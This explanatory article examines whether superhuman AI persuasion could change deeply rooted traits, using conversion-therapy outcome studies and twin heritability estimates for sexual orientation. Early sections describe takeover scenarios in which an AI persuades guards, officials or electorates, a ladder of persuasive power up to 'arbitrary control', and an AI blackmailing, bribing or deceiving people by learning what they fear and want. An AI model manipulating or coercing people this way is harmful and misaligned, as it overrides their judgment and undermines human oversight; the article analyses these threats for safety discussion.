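# Limits of superhuman persuasion on deeply rooted human dispositions

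## The argument that some human traits cannot be talked away

Superhuman persuasion is the hypothetical ability of an artificial intelligence to be clearly better than the most persuasive humans at changing what people believe, want or do through communication. It matters in AI safety because in several accounts of how an AI might take power, the AI does so by winning over a guard, an official or an electorate. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether such an ability could exist and what its limits would be.

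Dispositions are lasting tendencies to feel, want or react in a certain way, such as sexual attraction, personality traits and basic values. Some people hold that no persuader, however clever, could talk a person out of them. Their usual evidence is the long record of failure of conversion therapy, which researchers call sexual orientation change efforts. The term covers treatments, counselling, religious programmes and private attempts to change whom a person is attracted to.

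A short version of the argument comes from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and began with an essay on economics. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit argued that economists apply too many ordinary assumptions to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or outdoes people at nearly all mental work), including that human preferences are fairly stable and fairly self-interested.

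Kulveit suggests that, next to an AI far more capable than any human, adults might be in roughly the position of a five-year-old with her parents. Parents can usually change their child's preferences. They sometimes use coercion or manipulation, but often they just point out consequences, work out what she would want if she thought further, or put her in a new situation. They also know far more about the world than she does, so an adult could easily exploit her. And she naturally picks up much of their outlook. Christian parents, for example, tend to have a five-year-old who believes in God. Kulveit suggests that adults might need laws like those for children, to protect their minds from some kinds of interference.

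Readers objected that parents have much less power than this. The milder objection was that children's preferences are strong enough to sway their parents. According to the commenter who raised it, small children affect household spending so much that cinema attendance among people aged 35 to 44 follows the same pattern as attendance among children. Children get their tastes largely from friends and the media around them, and parents have less say than they hope. But if friends and cartoons can shape a child's tastes, then those tastes are open to influence, and an AI might come to resemble the friend more than the parent.

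The stronger objection was that Kulveit's claim is "basically false" for many of the things parents would most like to change. The commenter's main example was sexual orientation. They argued that countries ban conversion therapy because it tortures children and drives some to suicide, not because lawmakers fear it will work. They interpreted laws against grooming and abuse the same way.

This argument relied on heritability, which is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences, given the environments in that population. Many traits are substantially heritable, and the commenter took this to mean that parents have very little control over what their child will be like. Others on the forum share this view. Byrnes, in *Heritability*, calls a version of it "the bio-determinist child-rearing rule-of-thumb", which says that what parents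 do makes little difference to the kind of adult a child becomes.

The point about law was a reply to Kulveit's remark that adults may try to change a child's taste in food but not, for their own advantage, a child's sexual preferences. Other readers of the essay doubted that any such law exists. One reply was that lawmakers have no good way to track a change of preference, so they forbid the result, sexual relationships between adults and minors. None of this settles how malleable children are, because a legislature can ban a practice either because it works or because it injures people, and the text of the ban will often look the same.

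### The argument in steps

Nobody in the thread laid the reasoning out formally. The version below extends it from parents to AI and includes the assumption that each step needs.

1. People have made strong, prolonged efforts to change sexual orientation, and the efforts failed. This assumes that the efforts really were strong (skilled, sustained, with participants who wanted to change) and that somebody measured attraction itself well enough to tell failure from success.
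2. The efforts failed because of the target and not because of the technique. This assumes that the techniques were good enough, and different enough from one another, for their shared failure to point at the trait. Doctors bled patients with pneumonia for centuries to no use, and the fault lay in the bleeding. If heritability is to support the step, it also has to be true that heritable traits resist deliberate change, which is no part of the definition of heritability.
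3. An AI that can only communicate has no better lever than the human persuaders had. This assumes that people have already tried more or less everything that words, images and relationships can do, so that greater intelligence would buy a more skilful use of the same means.
4. So the trait is safe from AI persuasion. This assumes that the AI will keep to communication. To reach "deep traits" in general, it must also be true that personality and values behave like sexual orientation.

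"Safe" in the last step means only that the trait survives. The person who has it may still come to harm, which was the commenter's point about conversion therapy.

### Four things a persuader might change

A man who is attracted to men may believe that this is wrong, oppose gay marriage and marry a woman. His attraction is a disposition. That it is wrong is a belief, something he takes to be true. His opposition to gay marriage is an attitude. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, and pollsters usually measure it on a rating scale. His marrying a woman is behaviour.

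Belief, attitude, behaviour and disposition can change separately. Suppose a man is attracted to men, but his upbringing teaches him that the Bible condemns homosexuality, leads him to oppose gay marriage and steers him towards marrying a woman. Later, a friend's arguments and some years of reading convince him that his church has misread the Bible. His support for gay marriage rises from 10 to 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and he may or may not leave his wife. His attraction to men stays the same throughout. A programme that counted his wedding as a cure would have mistaken a change in behaviour for a change in disposition.

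In much of the LessWrong exchange, the two sides are discussing different items on this list. The word "preference" makes this hard to see, because economists commonly infer preferences from choices, and by that standard the man's wedding shows a preference for marrying a woman. Kulveit's best examples of parental influence are a belief (God exists) and an attitude (warmth towards one's country). Tastes in food are closer to dispositions, though nobody thinks of them as especially deep. The objector's best example is a disposition of the kind most resistant to change. Parents could easily be good at passing on a religion and very bad at changing an orientation, in which case both sides would be right about their own examples. It remains an open question which of the four an AI would need to change to get what it wanted.

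### What counts as superhuman

Scholars who write about AI and persuasion define persuasion in roughly the same way. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats it as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making, which excludes more direct methods such as coercion. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses open argument that anyone can question, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) make the same distinction for generative AI, calling a system rationally persuasive when it relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, and manipulative when it plays on cognitive biases or misrepresents information. Lying therefore counts as persuasion, but threatening someone with a gun, simply paying them, or physically intervening, such as by drugging them, does not.

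Writers agree less on how much better than people a persuader must be to count as "superhuman". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, uses "superpersuasion" in the headline for experiments in which AI systems beat expert human persuaders at changing views on policy and raising money for charity. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, sets a higher threshold. Linch describes three tiers of human ability, which are the median person, the median professional at their own job (a salesperson selling, a diplomat negotiating) and the human peak (Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political conversation, Zhou Enlai at diplomacy). Superhuman persuasion would be meaningfully better than the peak on several important dimensions. Linch thinks the AI systems of mid-2026 fall short of this, placing them between the professional and the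 peak in laboratory conversations, and between the median person and the professional outside the laboratory.

Linch also says that a superhuman persuader need not have "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack human thinking as malicious code hijacks a program, or be an impossibly good arguer. Other people do mean such abilities by the term, which causes much of the disagreement. One participant has ranked the possibilities, from persuaders who plainly exist to powers that may be impossible.

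| Level | What the persuader can do | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Convince people of some things, but less well than a friend or a fairly good salesman | None: AI is already here |
| Ordinary human | Match a relative who badly wants something, or the best salesman at the local car dealership | People often persuade by giving something in return, and an AI has no money or status of its own to give |
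| Charismatic leader | Give people wholly new goals, such as devoting their lives to a cause | Such leaders may owe their success to circumstances: Rasputin found a royal couple desperate about a sick son |
| Charismatic leader at scale | Do this to great numbers of people at once, with a different approach to each | Advertisers and religions already tailor their messages, and finer tailoring may add little |
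| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible | Hypnotists seem to need suggestible subjects who are ready to go along |
| Arbitrary control | Make a body do anything it is capable of, by playing it the right sound | Brains may be too chaotic to predict, and speech too narrow a channel to steer them |

The ladder's author would be surprised to see anything above the charismatic leader at scale. The nearest thing to evidence for arbitrary control comes from experiments in which researchers triggered seizures in rats by activating chosen neurons. This required putting light-sensitive proteins into the rats' brains and shining light directly on the exposed tissue, which is far more direct access to the brain than conversation allows. A seizure is also a crude breakdown, and probably much easier to cause than a purposeful act.

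The best-known denial comes from the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." He is very likely right, but he has chosen the hardest possible case for a persuader, who gets only ten words to bring about an act that nearly everyone resists. His example counts against the most extreme claims about persuasion, but it tells us little about what a trusted adviser could get the same person to do over a year, especially if the adviser asked for something smaller.

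Believers in the middle rungs also have an argument that does not depend on hypnosis. Very effective salespeople, politicians and cult leaders each persuade some people and fail with others, but most people may be susceptible to somebody. A system that combined all their skills, and chose the right one for each listener, could then win over most people most of the time using only methods that some human has already used. It would still fail with some people and on some subjects, which this sense of "superhuman" allows. The title of another LessWrong post, *slightly super persuasion will do*, sums up a related view, that a small margin over humans would be enough to cause trouble.

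None of the rungs measures how deep a change goes. A leader who gets followers to abandon their families for a cause has greatly changed their beliefs and behaviour, but has not necessarily changed whom any of them finds attractive. An AI could therefore be far more persuasive than any human, and the argument from conversion therapy would still be sound.

### Blackmail, bribes and drugs

The dispute also changes when persuasion includes more than talk. One LessWrong reader recalled thinking for a year and a half that superpersuasion made no sense unless it meant hypnosis and drugs. The reader had taken the word to mean ordinary conversation that somehow ended in agreement, until a friend explained that it was also supposed to cover blackmail, bribery, deception, hypnotism and drugs. The reader came to regard the word as self-defeating, since most people also take it to mean ordinary conversation.

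The wider list makes scepticism harder to maintain. A commenter on *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, also on LessWrong, concluded that the most effective way to persuade people is to blackmail or bribe them and convince them that you will follow through. People can do something without believing it is good. The commenter thought that if blackmail and bribery count as persuasion, AI will obviously become far better at it than people, because it can find out what each person fears and wants.

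That conclusion depends heavily on how persuasion is defined. Linch takes a middle course and excludes only "unskilled" coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun, and "unskilled" financial inducement. Blackmail is then a borderline case, because the threat is coercion, but discovering the secret and making the threat believable take skill, much of it verbal.

Blackmail and deception can influence a married man without changing his attraction to men. A blackmailer who threatens to tell his wife about the attraction can get his money, his silence or his vote, but the threat works only because the attraction is there. A deceiver who feeds him false news about a candidate changes a belief and leaves the attraction alone. A drug might conceivably act on a disposition directly, but the argument doesn't cover drugs because they are not communication.

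### "Far enough" and "too late"

The commenter who brought up conversion therapy grants that sufficiently advanced technology would make it possible to persuade people into arbitrary things, and that some form of paternalism would probably be necessary in the long run. The commenter agrees with Kulveit on this point but disagrees about timing. The commenter expects the period of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a collapse with no recovery) to be over by the time anyone can rewrite preferences at will. Either the catastrophe will already have happened, or humanity will have reached a lasting state of safety. Massive preference change would then come too late to affect that risk.

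This is a forecast about the order in which technologies will arrive, and the failure of conversion therapy cannot support it. The forecast also depends on what "superhuman persuasion" means. Linch, who considers it a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover, is thinking of an AI that is better than Clinton at politics, while the commenter is thinking of one that can make anybody want anything. The two views can both be right, because the first ability could arrive early even if the second arrives late or never. Linch has also come to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated.

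## Attempts to change sexual orientation and their results

People have clearly tried hard to change sexual orientation, but it is harder to show that they failed than those who cite conversion therapy as evidence tend to assume. Researchers have rarely measured attraction in the same people before and after an attempt, and have even more rarely compared them with people who were not trying to change.

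### What people tried

According to the UK government's *Conversion therapy* (2021), a review of 46 studies with 30 new interviews, conversion therapy began in the early to mid-twentieth century, when doctors regarded homosexuality as a mental disorder. Psychoanalysts looked for its origin in a patient's early relationship with his parents, and commonly saw him several times a week for years. Other doctors tried hypnosis, or hormones that amounted to chemical castration. Courts sometimes ordered treatment, as with the mathematician Alan Turing.

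Psychiatrists castrated patients, including homosexual people, until the last third of the twentieth century, according to *The Historical Development of Immunoendocrine Concepts of Psychiatric Disorders and Their Therapy*. *A brief historic overview of sexual and gender diversity in neuroscience* records that other doctors offered so-called "sex psychopaths" lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. These operations were not persuasion, and castration is also a poor test of whether attraction can change direction, because losing desire for men does not make a man desire women.

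Aversion therapy came out of behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour as learned through association and reward. *An Inclusive History of LGBTQ+ Aversion Therapy* (Davison, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) describes how British hospitals practised it, mainly in the 1960s and 1970s. A therapist showed a man erotic pictures of men while giving him electric shocks or a drug that made him sick, in the hope that the pictures would come to repel him. In some versions the man worked the slide projector himself and could avoid the shock by moving to the next slide. In others he found that the button did nothing, and he had to wait for the shock. *Nurses and subordination* (Dickinson, Cook and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with fifteen nurses who had given treatments for "sexual deviation", many of which were painful and distressing. Some of the nurses had thought it was their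 job to follow whatever orders they received.

Behaviour therapists had some reason to expect that they could change sexual orientation. They were using the same theory of learning to treat phobias, exposing patients to what they feared in small steps and teaching them to relax. That work later contributed to cognitive behavioural therapy, now the most widespread talking treatment in the UK. Most practitioners gave up aversion therapy for homosexuality because so few patients changed. Their work on phobias makes it hard to blame this failure on a complete lack of working methods, although teaching patients to feel disgust is a different task from helping them unlearn a fear.

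A few clinicians checked their results with a device that records changes in penis size, which are harder to fake than answers to questions. The Australian psychiatrist Neil McConaghy, who used it on men he had treated in Sydney, concluded that aversion therapy had not changed their orientation. Many of them, however, said they felt less driven to act on it.

Today's change efforts consist mostly of talk and prayer. Practitioners attribute same-sex attraction to childhood trauma, addiction, sin or demons, and they combine counselling with prayer and occasionally exorcism. Exodus International, the best-known network of Christian ministries offering such help, closed in 2013, and a growing number of former leaders of such groups have publicly rejected their own methods. Much of the effort involves no practitioner. Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues note in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal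 Examination* (2026) that people rely on private effort, righteous living and church counselling more often than on psychotherapy. Those who try to change on their own avoid people they find attractive, suppress sexual thoughts, or punish themselves for having them.

Researchers disagree about how long a typical attempt lasts. Sullins (2022), in *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, puts it at less than a year. Meyer and Blosnich (2022), in a commentary under the same title, reply with figures from surveys by other researchers. In one, participants had gone through three episodes on average, each lasting between a week and four and a half years. In another, the average duration was 4.7 years. In a Canadian survey of 910 people who had been through change efforts, 30 per cent reported more than five attempts. These figures make it unlikely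 that people gave up too soon.

### How much they wanted to change

Most people enter conversion therapy voluntarily, though often under considerable pressure. Some of the people interviewed for the UK government's review feared eternal damnation, and others feared losing everyone they knew. "When your church is your universe, you will do anything to stay in it," one man said. Another interviewee spent three days locked in her bedroom before she agreed to seek help. The American Psychological Association describes most participants in the research as white men who say their religion is extremely important to them.

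The participants had about as strong a reason to change as anyone could have. That helps the argument from conversion therapy, since nobody can blame the failures on weak motivation. But it also makes the participants' testimony hard to rely on. A man who believes his salvation depends on changing, and who has told his congregation God has healed him, will be inclined to report a change whether or not one has happened.

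Several of the British interviewees said they had tried to persuade themselves that the treatment had worked, because their churches had told them it would work only if they had faith. One woman described a placebo effect that lasted days or weeks, "not even a month". A gay man who had become co-leader of a conversion course said that the longer he deceived himself and others, the harder it became to admit that nothing had changed. A researcher who surveyed either of them while they were deceiving themselves would have recorded a success.

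### Surveys and reviews

Dehlin and colleagues carried out the largest survey of its kind in 2015, among current and former members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church). According to the UK government review, 1,019 respondents had tried to change their sexual orientation. None of them reported that their same-sex attraction had gone, and one now identified as heterosexual. Only about 3 per cent reported any change at all. Some of those meant that they had stopped acting on their attraction or no longer thought it defined them, so the share whose attraction had shifted even slightly must be smaller.

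Like nearly all the others, the survey relied on what people remembered and chose to report. It also doesn't show whether the few people who changed their behaviour maintained the change.

The British interviews had similar results. Of the 30 interviewees, 27 had tried to change their orientation, and some of them had also tried to change their gender identity. Two of the 30 now called themselves heterosexual, and both had married someone of the opposite sex. The man believed that conversion therapy had changed him. The woman was less sure, since she had felt some attraction to men while she identified as a lesbian. Several others said they behaved differently or felt less "compulsive" about sex, but they were still attracted to their own sex.

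*Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009), a report by an American Psychological Association task force, concluded that no study published between 1999 and 2007 was good enough to show whether efforts to change sexual orientation work or are safe. It also concluded that people were unlikely to succeed in reducing their attraction to the same sex or increasing their attraction to the other. Defenders of change efforts quote the first conclusion and opponents quote the second. The two are compatible, because there can be good reason to doubt a treatment works even without a decent trial of it.

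The task force also distinguished attraction from identity and behavior. It thought that some people change how they label themselves or how they behave, perhaps only for a while. Some become skilled at ignoring same-sex attraction and go on to lead "outwardly heterosexual lives", though this seemed less common among people who had felt no attraction to the other sex to begin with.

The UK government's reviewers searched research from 2000 to mid-2020 and found only six articles that dealt mainly with whether orientation changes. These tended to be among the weaker studies. Nobody had run a randomised trial of the modern methods, and the reviewers thought ethical concerns would probably prevent one. They found no robust evidence that conversion therapy works.

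### People who say that they changed

Some people disagree, including some of the participants. In 2003 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who had earlier helped remove homosexuality from the American list of mental disorders, published a study of 200 people who said that they had gone from a homosexual to a heterosexual orientation. According to the summary in *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* (Sullins, 2024), about two thirds of them moved somewhat towards heterosexuality on at least one of attraction, behaviour and label, and a small minority shifted more or less completely.

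Spitzer had recruited people because they reported a change, so the study could not show how often change efforts succeed. It also could not show whether the reports were true. In 2012 Spitzer accepted that the critics were largely right on both points and apologised to gay people.

Sullins, a sociologist at the Ruth Institute and the Catholic University of America, has since published two studies with a similar design. The 2024 paper covers 72 American men who had finished their change efforts, from a larger group recruited through therapy networks and religious organisations. They were very religious, with 83 per cent attending services at least weekly. Most had tried several kinds of help, commonly religious support groups, pastoral counsellors and same-sex retreats, and more than half had seen a psychologist. The men rated themselves as they were at the time of the study and as they remembered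 being six months before they sought help.

Sullins (2026), in *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects*, surveyed 183 people from 30 countries. Experts who worked with people leaving a gay or bisexual life shared the invitation to take part through their networks. To qualify, a person had to report that their same-sex attraction or behaviour had stopped or greatly decreased, or that they had given up a lesbian, gay or bisexual identity. Participants compared the past year with the period when their same-sex attraction had been strongest.

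The table gives the average answers before and after. Higher numbers mean stronger attraction or more frequent sex. The scales run from 1 to 7, except that the 2024 questions about sex run from 1 to 5.

| What changed | 72 men (Sullins, 2024) | 129 men (Sullins, 2026) | 54 women (Sullins, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction to own sex | 5.6 to 4.0, on one scale from heterosexual (1) to homosexual (7) | 6.0 to 3.8 | 6.1 to 1.9 |
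| Attraction to other sex | Same scale as above | 2.2 to 3.6 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| Sex with own sex | 2.3 to 1.4 | 3.4 to 1.3 | 4.5 to 1.0 |
| Sex with other sex | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Label | 39% no change; 19% changed fully to heterosexual | 45% now identify as heterosexual | 65% now identify as heterosexual |

Even if every answer is accurate, these successes are far from what most people imagine when they hear that a gay man has become straight. In the 2024 group, 23 of the 72 men moved from the homosexual side of the scale to the heterosexual side, and 32 were still on the homosexual side afterwards. Among the 23, sex with men fell to the lowest point on the scale, but sex with women hardly increased. This fits Sullins's conclusion that the efforts "supported conformity to strong religious norms against homosexual behavior, but not attractions".

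The 2026 survey shows the same gap between behaviour and attraction, at least among the men. Everyone who had once frequently had sex with people of their own sex now reported doing so little or not at all. Yet of the 101 men who had once been strongly attracted to men, 41 still were, and only 39 had dropped to a low level. The women reported far more change in attraction, with 44 out of 50 going from high to low, but they did not report much attraction to men in its place.

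Sullins also compared people who had received therapy for their sexuality with people who had received no therapy of any kind. Among men who had once been strongly attracted to men, and who had either changed clearly or stayed the same, 17 of the 44 with such therapy reported the drop, against 12 of the 22 without. Where the therapy aimed specifically at attraction, 8 of 26 did. These differences could be due to chance. Still, the men who had therapy did no better than the men who didn't, even in a group selected for having changed, which is a problem for defenders of the practice. Among women, 24 of 25 with therapy reported the drop, against 3 of 5 without, but five women are too few to support much of a conclusion.

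This kind of evidence has several more general problems. The 2026 survey compared participants' current attraction, at an average age of about 50, with its lifetime peak, and anyone's attraction will look weaker by that comparison. Lefevor and colleagues add that people's present situation affects how they remember the past. Those still committed to changing tend to remember the effort as helpful, while those who have given up tend to remember it as damaging. People may also report a change because they hope for one.

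In 2018, Santero, Whitehead and Ballesteros published an analysis of the data later used in 2024. According to the UK government's review, the journal retracted it because of concerns about the statistics. Sullins says the reasons had nothing to do with the quality of the data or with misconduct.

Sullins fairly objects that many of the surveys that find no change recruit only people who currently identify as lesbian, gay or bisexual, which leaves out anyone who has dropped that label. Spitzer's study and the 2026 survey have roughly the opposite problem, like a study of nicotine patches that asks only former smokers and concludes that patches always work. A study can avoid both problems by recruiting people who are trying to change, recording their attraction, and following up later.

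### Following people over time

Stanton Jones and Mark Yarhouse assessed people in religious change programmes repeatedly over seven years. By Sullins's account, just over half of 63 participants reported some increase in heterosexual attraction, romantic thoughts and fantasies. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the programmes from changes that would have happened anyway. The American Psychological Association's task force considered an earlier report on the study fatally flawed because of its unreliable measures and unsuitable statistical tests.

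Yarhouse was also on the five-person team, led by Lefevor, that published the most careful test so far in *Archives of Sexual Behavior* in 2026. The team deliberately included people who disagree with one another: religious and secular, conservative and liberal, heterosexual and LGBTQ+. Christopher Rosik, the second author, has published with Sullins. The team registered its questions and planned analyses in advance, which made it harder for any member to search afterwards for a result they liked.

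The participants were American adults who had been baptised in the Mormon church, and about half still belonged to it. All reported some same-sex attraction or behaviour, an LGBTQ+ or "same-gender attracted" identity, or a gender identity that differed from their sex at birth. The researchers recruited them through social media groups of differing outlooks, newspapers, podcasts and therapy organisations. In 2022, 567 people took part, and 322 of them returned in 2024. Of those, 315 answered the questions about change efforts both times. Most were white, about 60 per cent were men, and their average age was 34.

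Three quarters of participants had tried at some time to reduce, change or eliminate their same-sex attraction, behaviour or orientation. In 2022, only 43 people (14 per cent) were still trying or had stopped within the past year, and by 2024 this was true of only 16 of those 43. The 43 were more religious than the other participants and much more likely to wish they were exclusively heterosexual, but they were about as attracted to their own sex.

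The researchers then compared how much each group's attractions had changed over the two years. Participants rated their attraction on a seven-step scale from none to very strong, and the researchers calculated the change from these ratings instead of asking participants whether they had changed. This made participants less tempted to report a result they hoped for. The comparison excluded transgender and nonbinary participants and covered 39 people who had recently been trying to change their orientation and 226 who had not.

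Same-sex attraction rose by 0.04 of a step among people trying to change their orientation and fell by 0.03 among the others, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The paper gives inconsistent figures for attraction to the other sex, but in no version is the difference between the groups significant. The researchers also asked about sexual aversion, in case people had come to feel repelled by one sex or less repelled by the other, and again found no significant difference between the groups.

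People who had been trying to change their sexual orientation had more sex with people of their own sex in 2024 than in 2022, the opposite of what they intended. The increase was about the same among people who had not been trying to change.

The paper reports labels only for the whole group. The share identifying as gay or lesbian rose from 59 to 63 per cent, and the share preferring "same-gender attracted", a term common among religious people who avoid the word "gay", fell from 8 to 6 per cent. At the start, people who were trying to change used much the same labels as the rest of the group.

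Only 39 people in the study were trying to change, so it could have missed a small effect. Its averages and spreads are hard to reconcile with an average fall in same-sex attraction of more than roughly a fifth of a step, relative to the people who were not trying. In the 2026 survey of people who said they had changed, men recalled a fall of more than two steps and women more than four, on a scale of the same length. A few people in the study could have changed a lot without moving the average much, but the researchers again found no difference between the groups in the shares whose attraction rose, fell or stayed the same.

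The study could have missed a real effect in several ways. Participants who report a change often say it came when they first began trying, and many had probably begun years before 2022. Most of the comparison group had also tried at some point, so the study compares people who were trying recently mainly with people who used to try. Someone whose attraction, behaviour and identity had become entirely heterosexual by 2022 could not have joined. The researchers didn't ask how intensively people were trying or whether they had professional help, and 43 per cent of the original participants never came back.

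The study therefore supports the professional consensus that change efforts do not change attraction, though it cannot show that nobody has ever succeeded. Lefevor and colleagues also say that the consensus has rested on weaker evidence than the public and many lawmakers believe. The first step of the argument from conversion therapy still holds in a modest form. Many highly motivated people have tried for years, by quite different methods, and there is no good evidence that their efforts redirected their attraction. The evidence is stronger for men than for women, because most researchers have left women out or included only small numbers of them. None of these studies shows whether attraction sometimes shifts without anyone trying to shift it.

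### Harm

In the same study, people who were trying to change in 2022 or had just stopped were more depressed than the others, scoring 9.7 against 6.9 on a standard questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. They also reported lower well-being and less support from family and friends. Two years later, most of them had given up, and the gap in well-being was no longer significant. They still had less support from friends and were somewhat more depressed, at 7.8 against 5.9, though both scores count as mild. The groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts and behaviour in either year, and the overall test for a difference in health in 2024 was not significant.

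Nobody measured these people's depression before they first tried to change. Trying may have made them depressed, or unhappiness about their sexuality may have led them to try. Both could easily be true of the same person.

Researchers have argued most fiercely about suicide, and much of the argument concerns one nationally representative American survey of 1,518 lesbian, gay and bisexual adults. Blosnich and colleagues reported in 2020 that respondents who had received treatment to change their orientation had twice the odds of having ever considered suicide, and 88 per cent higher odds of a suicide attempt causing minor injury. Sullins objected that some of these suicidal thoughts and attempts could have happened before the treatment. Sullins instead compared harm around the time of the survey, found no difference between people who had received treatment and those who had not, and concluded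 that concerns about harm were no reason to ban the practice.

Meyer and Blosnich accept the point about timing but reject Sullins's solution. The survey asked people when they last received treatment, not when they started it. If someone started at 16, attempted suicide at 17 and stopped at 19, Sullins's method would place the attempt before the treatment. Respondents were 18 on average when they last received treatment and about 33 when they were surveyed, so a question about the past year could easily miss suicide attempts in their teens. Sullins also adjusted for psychological distress, which would remove part of the effect if treatment leads to suicide attempts by causing distress.

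These objections are convincing, but they leave the question of cause open, because neither side can establish the order of events from the survey. The case for harm also rests on other surveys, from several countries, that have found more depression or suicidal behaviour among people who have been through change efforts, many of whom blame the efforts. Some small studies, mostly of conservative religious participants, have found no harm on average.

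In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors regulates speech based on viewpoint when applied to a counsellor who only talks with her clients, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it more strictly. The Court called the question before it "a narrow one" and did not decide whether conversion therapy works.

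## What heritability and stability show, with sexual orientation as the example

We can infer almost nothing about whether a persuader could change a trait from the fact that it is partly genetic, and less than one might expect from the fact that it rarely changes. People who attribute the failures of conversion therapy to the trait rather than the technique often cite both facts about sexual orientation, and they are roughly right about them.

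### How twin studies work

Most estimates of heritability come from studies of twins who grew up together. Identical (monozygotic, or MZ) twins have the same genes, while fraternal (dizygotic, or DZ) twins, like other full siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

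Researchers measure how alike twins are with a correlation, r, which is 0 when twins are no more alike than strangers and 1 when they are exactly alike. From the correlations for identical twins (rMZ) and fraternal twins (rDZ), they calculate three shares of the differences between people, which add up to 1.

- h², the heritability, is the share that goes with genetic differences.
- c², the shared environment, is the share that goes with anything non-genetic that makes twins in one family alike, such as their parents' income or religion.
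- e², the non-shared environment, is what remains. It covers whatever makes even identical twins differ, including an illness that only one of them had, plain chance and errors of measurement.

Identical twins have all their genes and their home in common, so rMZ = h² + c². Fraternal twins have their home and half of the varying genes in common, so rDZ = ½h² + c². Subtracting one equation from the other leaves half of h², and the rest follows:

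h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

Suppose that identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.28. Then h² is twice the difference between the correlations, or 0.44, c² is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one, or 0.06, and e² is one minus the identical correlation, or 0.50. In this population, 44 per cent of the variation in the trait is associated with genetic differences between people. This doesn't mean that 44 per cent of any one person's trait comes from their genes, just as we can't say how much of a single rectangle's area comes from its width.

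The formulas assume that identical twins don't get more similar treatment than fraternal twins in any way that affects the trait. If they do, h² comes out too high. The formulas also assume that the effects of different genes add up, and that people don't choose partners who resemble them on the trait.

### Estimates for sexual orientation

*Genetic and Environmental Effects on Same-sex Sexual Behavior* (Långström, Rahman and colleagues, 2008) applied this method to Swedish twins aged 20 to 47. The researchers invited every pair in the national twin registry in which both twins were alive and living in Sweden. The final sample was 3,826 same-sex pairs. The survey didn't ask about attraction, so the researchers studied whether people had ever had a same-sex sexual partner.

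Among men, the correlation was 0.39 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins. The formulas give an h² of 0.40, a c² of −0.01 and an e² of 0.61. Among women, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.27, which give an h² of 0.18, a c² of 0.18 and an e² of 0.64. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that does not allow negative shares, and its estimates were almost the same.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The 95 per cent confidence interval for heritability runs from 0 to 0.59 for men and from 0 to 0.49 for women. Same-sex partners are uncommon, so even a large registry contains few informative pairs. Of the 807 male identical pairs, there were only 7 in which both twins had had a male partner and 64 in which just one had. These counts are consistent with a correlation of 0.39. If a man in one of these pairs had had a male partner, there was an 18 per cent chance that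 his twin had too, against about 5 per cent for male identical twins overall. The correlation describes an underlying tendency that the model assumes everyone has to some degree and that leads to the behaviour only above a threshold.

Older studies suggested a much stronger genetic influence. In 1952, Kallmann reported that all 37 gay men in his sample with an identical twin had a twin who was also gay. Bailey, Vasey and colleagues (2016), in *Sexual Orientation, Controversy, and Science*, explain that researchers used to find gay twins through advertisements and word of mouth. A man whose twin is also gay is more likely to hear about such a study and has less reason to avoid taking part. In studies that recruited this way, the typical rate at which an identical twin shared the orientation was 52 per cent, compared with about a quarter in studies that used registries or random samples.

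Bailey and colleagues estimate a heritability (h²) of 0.32, a shared environmental contribution (c²) of 0.25 and a nonshared environmental contribution (e²) of 0.43 from the better samples, with men and women combined. Their answer to whether sexual orientation is genetic is "Probably somewhat genetic, but not mostly so."

A much larger study in 2019 reached a similar figure without relying on twins. In *Large-scale GWAS reveals insights into the genetic architecture of same-sex sexual behavior*, Ganna, Verweij and colleagues searched the DNA of 477,522 people, mostly in Britain, for genetic variants that are more common among people who have had a same-sex partner. They compared about 107,000 pairs of relatives and estimated heritability at 32 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 11 to 54 per cent. The common variants they measured directly accounted for 8 to 25 per cent of the variation.

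Researchers linked five places in the genome to same-sex sexual behaviour, each with a tiny effect. At one of them, 4.0 per cent of men with one version had had a male partner, compared with 3.6 per cent of men with another. A score combining many variants explained less than 1 per cent of the differences in behaviour when tested on other groups, so nobody could use it to tell a person's orientation. The genetic influences on men and women overlapped only partly, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with close to 1 for most traits.

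Same-sex sexual behaviour depends on opportunity as well as desire, and Diamond warns in *Mining the Gaps* against treating the behaviour in this study as a measure of sexual orientation. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because Ganna and colleagues also found that largely the same genetic variants influence same-sex attraction, fantasies and identity.

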